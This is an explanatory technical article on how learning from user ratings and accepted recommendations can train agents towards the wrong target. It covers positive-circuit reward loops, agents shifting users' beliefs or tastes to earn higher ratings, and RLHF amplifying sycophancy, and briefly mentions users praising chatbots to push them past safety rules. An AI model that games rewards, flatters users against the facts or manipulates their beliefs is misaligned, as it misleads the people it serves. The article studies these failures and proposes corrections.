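# Reinforcement learning from user satisfaction and accepted recommendations: how agents learn the wrong target

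## How a person becomes part of a learning agent's environment

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score. Its early successes came from games and simulated machines, where the rules determine the score. A chess program, for example, is scored on whether it wins, loses or draws. Many systems now get their score from people instead. A video service counts clicks, a chatbot collects thumbs-up, and a coding assistant records whether the programmer kept its edit. Such a system acts on the same people who provide its score, and training pushes it towards whatever raises that score, whether or not that is what those people want from it.

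### States, actions and rewards

The learning system is the *agent*, and everything it cannot change at will is its *environment*. At each step $t$, the agent receives a description of the current situation, the *state* $S_t$, and chooses an *action* $A_t$. The environment then returns a new state $S_{t+1}$ and a number, the *reward* $R_{t+1}$. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy* $\pi$, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The environment responds according to $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and reward $r$. The agent usually starts without access to $p$.

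Training aims for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_{t+1}\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The expectation averages over randomness in both the policy and the environment. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters, and researchers call the agent myopic. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, it becomes worthwhile to accept a poor reward now to get better ones later, as when a chess player gives up a piece to win the game.

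The agent tries an action and receives a reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to more reward than usual more likely in similar states. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so the reward is the only thing that distinguishes good behaviour from bad in training. If an engineer rewards a chess program for capturing pieces, the program may learn to capture many pieces but still lose the game.

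### Three roles for one person

A user is outside the agent's direct control, so by the definition above the user belongs to the environment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the environment of Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, as a computer plus the person who oversees and directs the model in real use. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, recommend making the user part of the environment. They object to rewards from an expert who judges a proposed recipe or exercise plan before anyone has tried it, because an agent that learns from such judgements cannot discover anything the expert fails to appreciate. They argue that the user should instead eat the cake and report whether it was tasty, or exercise and report how tired they are. How well such a reward measures a consequence depends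 on whether the person can feel that consequence, as they easily can with taste.

A person does more in this loop than report on the cake. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator, built at Google for testing recommender systems, that needs separate code for each of the person's other roles. If $z_t$ is the user's state at step $t$, $A_t$ the set of items on offer and $c_t$ the user's choice, the simulator contains a choice model $p(c_t \mid A_t, z_{t-1})$ and a transition model $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, A_t, c_t)$. The developer then adds a reward, generally computed from the user's responses.

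The person supplies the reward. They can do this deliberately, by giving a rating or picking the better of two answers, or without meaning to. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) classifies engagement, gestures and facial expressions as implicit evaluations that an agent can learn from.

The person also decides whether a recommendation takes effect, because advice, unlike a chess program's move, needs someone to carry it out. A recommendation's *uptake* is whether the person accepts, follows or keeps what the agent recommends, and the *compliance function* is the probability of uptake for a given recommendation in a given situation. In one of the environments that Ie and colleagues describe, the user can see an item's topic before choosing it but discovers its quality only afterwards, so uptake depends on how the item looks in advance. The same seems true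 of most advice.

Finally, the person *has beliefs, trust and tastes that the agent's actions can alter*. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses $\theta$ for a person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function is $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so one action can change both the state of the world, $s$, and the person's cognitive state, $\theta$. The reward function $R_\theta$ also depends on $\theta$, because the same person may score the same event differently when their cognitive state changes.

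This inner state affects both of the other roles. Someone who trusts the agent more will probably follow more of its advice, and a person's beliefs about the agent also affect the feedback they give. Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied people who compare an agent's behaviours so that their preferences can guide its training. Their beliefs about the agent's capabilities significantly changed the preferences they gave, and simple interventions shifted those beliefs.

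An agent can therefore get more reward either by helping better or by changing $\theta$ so that the same help scores higher. Both work through the environment's rule $p$, and the formula for $J(\pi)$ counts the reward from each in the same way.

### Human models, explicit and implicit

To do well in such an environment, an agent has to represent in some way how people respond to its actions. This representation is its *human model*, and it can take two quite different forms.

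An explicit human model is a component that an engineer writes down or fits to data. The most common in reinforcement learning is the Boltzmann model, in which a person facing options with values $u_1, \dots, u_n$ picks option $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta u_j}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person chooses the better option. When two options differ in value by 1, a person with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one about 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 3$ about 95%. The model treats mistakes as random noise around a fixed set of values, so it leaves out systematic biases and changes in what the person values. Lindner and El-Assady object that real feedback is personal, depends on context and changes during the interaction. A doctor will probably check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant,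 and either may get tired as the day goes on.

More recent explicit models are less rigid. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps a list of numbers for each user and revises it after every turn. A simple program scores the user's next message on sentiment keywords and how well it stays on topic. The numbers move towards the remembered preferences the agent had just used if the score is above that user's running average, and away from them if it is below. The keyword scoring is crude, but an engineer can inspect what the system has recorded about a user.

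An implicit human model is part of the agent's policy, so it can't be inspected separately. Suppose that users give higher ratings to answers that begin with a compliment. Trial and error will make compliments more frequent, and the policy will then reflect a fact about people that no one programmed and no component states. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that the way users' preferences change is part of a recommender system's environment dynamics, which the system must model implicitly to maximise reward.

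Developers rely on the implicit kind for a practical reason. They can build faithful copies of a coding environment, but Jackson and colleagues note that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that models standing in for users inevitably introduce modelling error. Cursor instead trains on the reactions of real users. This removes the simulated user's error, but it also removes the only part of the system where someone could have inspected its assumptions about people.

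How much does an agent have to learn about its environment without an explicit model? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result for agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. They assume that the agent's chance of success on every goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. The policy alone then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each of the environment's transition probabilities $P$, with error

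$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with true probability 0.8 and an agent that handles sequences of 51 sub-goals perfectly, the error in the probability estimated from the agent's policy is at most 0.08. The proof uses either-or goals. The branch the agent starts on shows which one its policy treats as more achievable, and enough of these choices narrow down the probabilities. A myopic agent's policy provably reveals nothing useful about the probabilities, because choosing the best immediate action requires only a ranking of the actions, not an estimate of how likely each is to work.

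The theorem assumes an environment that the agent observes in full and whose probabilities never change, and a person satisfies neither condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement of full observation and extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from such an agent is less accurate. A recommender that learns to raise a single rating is also far from an agent that can pursue any goal on request. The safest reading is that the more varied and long-range the tasks an agent can carry out among people, the more it needs an accurate model of them.

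Researchers can examine an agent's model of the user more directly in large language models. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) took two copies of the same model and gave a conversation to only one. They compressed that copy's internal activity into 128 numbers, inserted these into the other copy, and adjusted the compression until the second copy answered multiple-choice questions about the user as the first would. They then edited the numbers to change the inferred value of one user attribute. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits flipped 78% of the answers about that attribute, compared with 21% when they steered the raw activity and 13% for a random change of the same size. In their examples, lowering the user's inferred income shifted travel recommendations towards cheaper options, and changing the inferred intent changed whether the model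 refused the same request.

The editing makes this persuasive. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that reading an attribute out of a model establishes little by itself. Probes of Llama-2-Chat-13B had recovered users' age from conversations with an accuracy of 0.98. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and letter sequences, with no language model, also reached 0.98, and it roughly matched the probes on gender, education and socioeconomic status. The information was already in the wording. Changing the model's representation of the user and watching its answers change is better evidence that the representation matters. Earlier researchers had already steered models in this way, and Holmov and colleagues do it with a stronger effect, although their edits also flipped attributes they had not targeted 37% of the time. The result also doesn't show that reward created the representation.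 Language models learn from human writing before any reinforcement learning starts, so they may well already have a model of humans by then.

### Target and proxy

The *target* is what the person actually wants from the agent, whether or not anyone measures it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used as the reward in place of the target. Training requires a number each time the agent acts, and what a person wants is not a number, so training nearly always uses a proxy. When people are the environment, the two most important proxies are uptake and the *satisfaction score*, which is a rating, reaction or survey answer in which a person says how content they are.

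The same quantity can be the target in one discussion and a proxy in another. Ie and colleagues describe a simulation with two kinds of content, "chocolate", which produces a lot of immediate engagement, and "kale", which produces less but tends to raise the user's satisfaction over time. In that simulation, engagement is a doubtful proxy for satisfaction. For someone learning Spanish, satisfaction is itself a proxy for learning. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a language tutor with exam results, which surely reflect learning better than a star rating does. But they would also let users' satisfaction fine-tune the reward function, and they describe optimising user feedback as the top-level goal. If satisfaction and learning conflict in that design, satisfaction determines how much weight the exam results get.

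In an invented example of this disagreement, a study assistant recommends one easy, medium or hard session to a student each evening. A session the student refuses adds nothing.

| Session | Student's average rating | Probability that the student accepts | Skill points if done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Medium | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Hard | 3.2 | 0.5 | 4 |

The student wants skill, so that is the target, but it appears only in the last column, which the assistant never sees. The easy session teaches the least, yet it scores highest in both columns the assistant can see. A developer who distrusted ratings might reasonably switch to acceptance, because what people do is more reliable evidence than what they say, but the assistant would still recommend the easy session.

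Real students sometimes rate this way. *Can active learning techniques simultaneously develop students' hard and soft skills?* reports earlier research in which students who had to work through material actively got better grades than students taught traditionally, but felt they were learning less because they took the effort as a sign of poor learning. In the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, however, students felt they learned more in the active sessions, possibly because people that far into their education judge their own progress better. How much ratings differ from actual learning seems to depend on who gives them.

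When an agent learns from a student's ratings, the process can go wrong in four ways. The rating can be insincere, as when the student taps five stars to close the rating window. A sincere rating can still be a poor measure of learning, because the student may have enjoyed a session that taught them little. The agent can change the student's beliefs, for instance by presenting an easy session as a demanding one, and get a high rating for progress that never happened. It can also change what the student wants, so that after some months of easy sessions the student no longer cares much about the skill.

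## What people's rewards and ratings measure

When a student gives a study assistant five stars, the assistant receives the number 5. The student first has to decide to respond, and the software has to determine which of its actions the rating refers to. Training then treats the rating as a quantity to increase, though the student may have meant it as a comment. Each step loses information, and researchers encountered most of these losses in early experiments where people rewarded a program by hand.

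### Rewarding an agent by hand

In May 2000, a program called Cobot began learning from the users of LambdaMOO, a text-only online world where people chat in shared rooms. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users to each other or saying nothing. Anyone in the room could type a command to reward or punish it. Cobot also counted a virtual hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. *Cobot* (2001), by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reports 63,123 actions over five months but only 3,171 rewards and punishments, from 254 users. Of these, 218 users responded 20 times or fewer, while one, "User M", responded 594 times, almost a fifth of the total. The developers gave Cobot a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, to keep the most active users from deciding everyone's experience.

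The software credited each user's response to the last action that Cobot had started on its own. But Cobot also answered people's questions, and a user who hugged it for a good answer was unknowingly rewarding whatever it had last done unprompted. Isbell and colleagues count these misdirected rewards as noise.

Cobot learned that User M liked "roll calls", a word game in which users sign up one after another to a shared sentiment, and its policy for User M came to choose them with probability 0.99. Yet the average reward per action fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. Novelty wears off, so an action that amuses people at first can later annoy them. Users who had got Cobot to behave as they wished, including User M, also responded less and less. Silence could therefore mean contentment, boredom or absence, and Cobot received a reward of zero in all three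 cases.

Later researchers tried predicting people's rewards instead of adding them up. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe TAMER, a method they had introduced in 2009. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for praise or another for blame. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER divides each key press among the agent's most recent actions. From these examples it fits a *reward model*, a model that predicts human feedback and whose prediction then serves as the reward. If $\hat{R}_H(s,a)$ is the predicted feedback for action $a$ in state $s$, the agent simply picks

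$$a = \arg\max_a \hat{R}_H(s,a).$$

This agent is myopic ($\gamma = 0$). Knox and Stone noticed that everyone who had trained agents on human reward had also discounted the future unusually heavily, and they explained why this helped.

### The positive circuits problem

People praise agents more than they blame them. Knox and Stone reexamined the feedback from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five had given more praise than blame, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had mostly praised their agents even though the agents could not clear ten lines a game.

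For a myopic agent this hardly matters, because it only compares the actions in front of it. An agent that adds up future praise is in a different position if its task ends at a goal, because reaching the goal also ends the praise. Suppose an owner is teaching a robot dog to go through a door. The owner gives +1 for each step towards the door, −0.5 for each step away and +10 for going through, which ends the session. The dog is one step from the door. If it steps back and then forward again, it is where it started and has gained 0.5. Repeating this forever is worth

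$$V_{\text{loop}} = (-0.5 + \gamma)(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots) = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Going through the door | Pacing back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 24.6 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 10 | unlimited |

When the discount factor is above about 0.976, the dog earns the most praise by stepping back and forth without ever going through the door. Without discounting, no finite bonus for going through the door can change that. Knox and Stone call this kind of loop a *positive circuit*. The owner could remove it by scolding each step away as hard as they praise each step forward, but they would first have to notice that their encouragement was causing it.

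They first tested the idea on the hill-climbing car, using 19 reward models from people who had already trained it successfully. When the agent maximised the undiscounted sum of predicted praise ($\gamma = 1$), all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 did. The agents were still learning, since with every model they collected more predicted praise per attempt at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$.

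Those trainers had taught a myopic agent, but they might have praised a far-sighted one differently. So Knox and Stone had 42 people each train an agent live in a small maze, at one of five discount factors. Success again fell as $\gamma$ rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one positive circuit. The trainers did adapt their feedback. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and above, most gave more blame than praise, and one trainer at 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. The balance of praise and blame was a poor guide to how well the agent was doing, because it partly reflected how the learning algorithm responded to that feedback.

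Heavy discounting avoids the loops, but the trainer then has to teach every step and can't convey the goal itself. Knox and Stone instead sent the agent back to the start each time it reached the goal, so that arriving no longer ended the praise. In the example, pacing earns an average of 0.25 per step, while a dog that repeatedly walks the whole path earns at least 1. With this change, agents at $\gamma = 0.99$ succeeded about as often as myopic ones, and they had learned more. When the experimenters blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents at $\gamma = 0.99$ found another way to the goal, and none of those with $\gamma$ below 0.9 did.

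The maze had only 30 squares, so the agent could recalculate every square's value between steps. In larger tasks, an agent has to focus on situations near its current one. When Knox and Stone imposed that limit, performance dropped sharply even with the restart. They suspect that the agent kept returning to places where it had already received praise and so never discovered the praise available further on.

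### Praise as a comment on progress

Positive circuits arise because the agent treats praise as something worth collecting. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) studied what trainers mean by praise. They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain squares. Participants rated every step from −50 to +50. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour, and in the last round every participant saw the dog avoid the forbidden squares but take a detour.

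Participants differed only in what they had seen the dog do before. Those who had watched it walk straight through the forbidden squares gave the first step of the last round an average of +9.8. Those who had seen the detour twice gave the same step −18.3, and those who had seen the perfect route gave it −10.8. A reward model whose only inputs are the situation and the action cannot represent this, because one group praised the same action in the same situation that the others blamed.

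MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people reward improvement, and they express this with the *advantage function*,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows its policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. If three routes are worth 2, 5 and 8, the middle one has an advantage of about +3 for an agent that nearly always takes the worst route, but −3 once the agent has learned to take the best. The best route's advantage shrinks to zero as the agent comes to take it every time, which would explain why Cobot's most devoted trainers went quiet.

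The advantage formula fits the dog experiment imperfectly. An agent that repeats what it always does has an advantage of zero, yet participants punished the unchanged dog at least as hard as the one that had got worse. They may have done so because the unchanged dog had ignored two rounds of scolding. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives stronger support to the idea that people praise improvement than to the exact formula.

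The same researchers built a learning method called COACH around the advantage function. It skips the reward model and adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly in proportion to the feedback $f$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Silence is $f = 0$ and changes nothing, so a trainer can stop praising a behaviour without erasing it. TAMER can unlearn a behaviour in that situation, MacGlashan and colleagues report, because it expects good actions to keep earning the same praise. They proved that COACH settles on a locally best policy if people's feedback matches the advantage function, and they used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop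 Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH could still behave sub-optimally, even with advantage feedback. They proved that a modified version converges whether the trainer's feedback expresses reward, advantage or simply which actions are right.

Another account treats rewards as messages. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), contrast two learners. One tries to collect as much reward as it can. The other asks which behaviour the teacher must have in mind, given the feedback so far. If $\pi^*$ is a candidate for that behaviour and $f_i$ is the feedback on action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, the second learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

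$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*).$$

This learner treats praise for a step forward as evidence that stepping forward is correct. Repeated praise only makes it more certain of this, so it has no reason to pace in front of the door.

Researchers can also use positive circuits to find out which kind of learner people have in mind. A teacher who expects the dog to collect rewards should avoid creating circuits, or remove them once the dog starts to pace, but a teacher who uses rewards as messages doesn't need to. In three sets of experiments, Ho and colleagues had people rate single actions, teach a dog that improved over time, and teach live algorithms of both kinds. People showed a strong bias towards using rewards as messages. Knox and Stone's trainers turned to blame when praise stopped working, which suggests that people can change this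 habit. Still, a designer who adds up people's praise is probably using it in a way that most of them did not intend.

### Surveys that few people answer

Unlike people who know they are training an agent, users of a video or news service come to watch or read, and most ignore requests for feedback. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), describe a large commercial recommender system that asks users to rate an item they recently consumed from 1 to 5. About 2% respond, and the service asks about only a small share of items, so roughly one interaction in thousands has a rating.

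People also give ratings early, sometimes before they know whether a recommendation helped. Someone who has just watched a video on fixing a tap can say whether they enjoyed it, but may not yet know whether its advice works.

Even so, the survey captures differences in satisfaction that viewing behaviour doesn't show. In more than two million interactions that included a survey answer, people who had finished the same fraction of an item often rated it very differently. A recommender that learns only from viewing time treats those people as equally satisfied.

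Most of the answers were high, and Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest that people tend to respond when they especially liked something. Suppose, for example, that 7,000 of 10,000 viewers are satisfied, and that 2.5% of the satisfied viewers answer but only 1% of the dissatisfied ones do. The service receives 175 satisfied answers and 30 dissatisfied ones. The response rate is about 2%, as on the real platform, but satisfaction appears to be 85% when it is really 70%. Surveying more people in the same way would make the 85% estimate more precise but no closer to 70%. Some kinds of bias are even harder to correct, because biased and unbiased users can provably give identical feedback.

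Because they had so few answers, the developers trained a model to predict the missing ratings. One part of the network learns which items to recommend, and another predicts whether a user would have given an item 4 or 5 stars. The second part uses the first part's representations of users and items because these are learned from viewing data, which are far more plentiful than ratings. To stop the second part from predicting that everyone is satisfied, the developers gave low ratings three to five times the weight of high ones during training. They then adjusted its predictions to match the observed proportion of high and low ratings. That proportion comes from the people who answered, so in the made-up case the adjustment would restore the 85%.

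The developers also found that a user's history and context, with no information about the item, predicted the answers as well as all the item's features did, although combining the two predicted them best. A rating therefore seems to reflect the person and the moment as much as the recommendation.

The prediction enters the reward by multiplication. If $R^e$ is the reward for engagement, such as time spent, and $p$ is the predicted probability that the user is satisfied, the best-performing version was roughly

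$$R = \begin{cases} p \cdot R^e & \text{if } p > 0.75,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An item with an engagement reward of $R^e = 20$ and a satisfaction probability of $p = 0.7$ falls below the threshold and earns nothing, however long people watch. Above the threshold, high engagement can still outweigh a lower chance of satisfaction. An item with $R^e = 20$ and $p = 0.8$ earns 16, while one with $R^e = 10$ and $p = 0.95$ earns 9.5.

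Christakopoulou and colleagues compared this reward with an engagement-only one on live users for over a month. "Satisfied engagement" rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. These changes are small, though the new reward affected only one of several components that propose items. A bigger concern is that the headline measure is itself a prediction of survey answers. It comes from a separate model with different inputs, but if both models learned from the same unrepresentative 2%, they could make the same errors. Users' actual responses are better evidence. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%, and users dismissed 3.03% fewer items, even though the satisfaction model wasn't trained on dismissals. The new reward probably made the recommendations somewhat more welcome to users.

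### Thanks and complaints in chat logs

Chatbot developers can collect feedback without a survey, because users often react in their next message. Some services also have reaction buttons, and Meta has trained a chat model on users' heart reactions, but a typed reply can explain what was wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such replies in two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains everyday use of GPT models, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots. They labelled 109 conversations by hand, marking where users praised the last answer, rephrased the request, pointed out an error or asked for missing information.

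More than half of users' later messages contained some feedback, so non-response is much less of a problem here than with surveys. But praise was rare, the reverse of what Knox and Stone found, probably because chat users aren't trying to train anything. They complain because they still need a better answer, and once they have it they leave or move on, much as Cobot's satisfied users did. If a developer treats silence as neutral, the answers that worked best may get no credit.

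The praise that does appear can be misleading. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, many users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules, and they praised it to encourage it to go further. This praise was communication in the sense that Ho and colleagues describe, but it came from users whom the developer would not have chosen to teach the model.

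Training on millions of conversations also requires software that recognises feedback. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. On their hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models can surely do better. The researchers used this detector in their larger comparisons, including the one on toxicity, so small differences in those results deserve some caution.

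Does the feedback improve a model anyway? Liu and colleagues tried several ways of using it on two small models from 2023. The simplest made answers that drew praise more likely and answers that drew complaints less likely. Another had GPT-4o-mini rewrite an answer to address the user's complaint, and then trained the small model to imitate the result. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also wrote fresh answers without seeing any feedback. These are the scores of one of the small models, Vicuna-7B, after training on WildChat:

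| Training | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Long, detailed requests (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praise encouraged, complaints discouraged | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers rewritten to address the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training Vicuna only on whether users were pleased barely changed its scores on short questions and slightly lowered them on long ones. Mistral-7B started from much lower scores and improved on both tests. Training on the content of the complaints helped Vicuna most on short questions and hurt it most on long ones. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that a complaint often reveals a wish the user had left unstated. A model trained on complaints may learn to guess at such wishes, which helps when a question is vague but hurts when the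 request already says what the user wants.

GPT-4 did the scoring in both tests, and a judge's scores can depend on what information it has. In a separate comparison on LMSYS, a reward model scored answers rewritten using the user's complaint against fresh answers written without it. Given only the original request, the model scored the rewritten answer higher just 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, that rose to 48%, so the rewritten answers still did no better than the fresh ones. Without the complaint, the model missed much of what the complaint had contributed, which fits the argument of *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026).

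## What happens when satisfaction scores are optimised

If a user mentions a false belief and a chat model answers the same question many times, some answers will correct the belief and others will go along with it. Training on a satisfaction score changes the proportion of each. Researchers use *sycophancy* to mean agreeing with or flattering a person against the facts or against their interest, and users' ratings are a plausible cause of it.

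### How training amplifies a behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on feedback makes a behaviour more common. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from the usual recipe, which maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

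Here $x$ is the user's message, $y$ an answer, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the starting model, and KL a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number $\beta$ is the *optimisation pressure*, or how strongly training moves the policy towards higher reward. It differs from the $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model of human choice, though the mathematics is similar. At the exact optimum, each answer's new probability is its old one times $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, divided by a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\beta = 1$, an extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other answers.

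Now let $g(x,y)$ measure any behaviour, for instance 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training changes the average of $g$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right).$$

The covariance is positive when the behaviour and high rewards tend to occur together. Training therefore increases any behaviour that is more common in the high-reward answers the model already gives than in its other answers, whether or not the behaviour caused the high reward.

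With only two outcomes the formula becomes simpler. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers agree with the user, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers, the share that agree changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Suppose that 30% of answers agree with a false belief and that agreement earns one extra point. At pressure 1, $m_1 = e \approx 2.72$, $m_0 = 1$ and $Z = 0.7 + 0.3 \times 2.72 \approx 1.52$. Agreement rises by $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 1.72 / 1.52 \approx 0.24$, to about 54%. At pressure 2 it reaches 76%. The same extra point raises agreement by much less in a model that rarely agrees with the false belief to begin with. If only 1% of its answers agree, pressure 2 raises that to about 7%.

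Average rewards can be misleading here because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every correction scores 1 point, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the remaining tenth are unusually charming and score 3. Agreeing answers average 0.3 points, so the reward seems to favour correction. Agreement does fall from 30% to 26% at pressure 0.5, but it rises to 71% at pressure 2. A developer who checked the model only after light training would wrongly conclude that optimising this reward reduces agreement.

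Some developers use the reward without retraining the model. They draw $N$ answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-$N$. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance result for this method, where $N$ sets the optimisation pressure. If answers that agree with the user always score higher than those that don't, and 30% of answers agree, the best of four agrees 76% of the time ($1 - 0.7^4$).

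The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction by adding a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions. They instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing each mistake and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-$N$ to an ordinary chat model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. Since the reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, a developer who looked only at their overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

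### Where the preference for agreement comes from

A reward model usually learns from people's choices between two answers. If raters pick the agreeing answer over the correcting one 73% of the time, the standard method gives the agreeing answer about one extra point of reward. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief being corrected. In an ordinary chat service, users rate the answers to their own questions.

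*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people prefer validating answers. The study used a language model to judge how strongly each answer in three human preference datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one.

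| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and it was often largest where the user was right and validation was appropriate. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is more concerning, and it fits the conjecture. But the collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so comparing them is a poor test of the conjecture.

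Models are often sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences, so human preferences can't fully explain sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One early stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. On all three tests, each model was at least 92% as sycophantic after that stage as after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

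This is consistent with the covariance formula, which describes only the change from the starting model. One of the three already agreed with users' stated opinions 92% of the time after fine-tuning, which left little room for an increase. All three also learned from fixed sets of comparisons. A company that keeps collecting its users' reactions and training on them may apply much more optimisation pressure.

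### A penalty for agreement

If the reward pays too much for agreement, one remedy is to subtract the excess. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 when an answer agrees with a false belief and 0 otherwise. Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward

$$r_{\text{corr}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the simple example, $\lambda$ is exactly 1 at any pressure, so the penalty cancels the extra point and agreement stays at 30%. The researchers prove that the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what the model learned from feedback on other matters.

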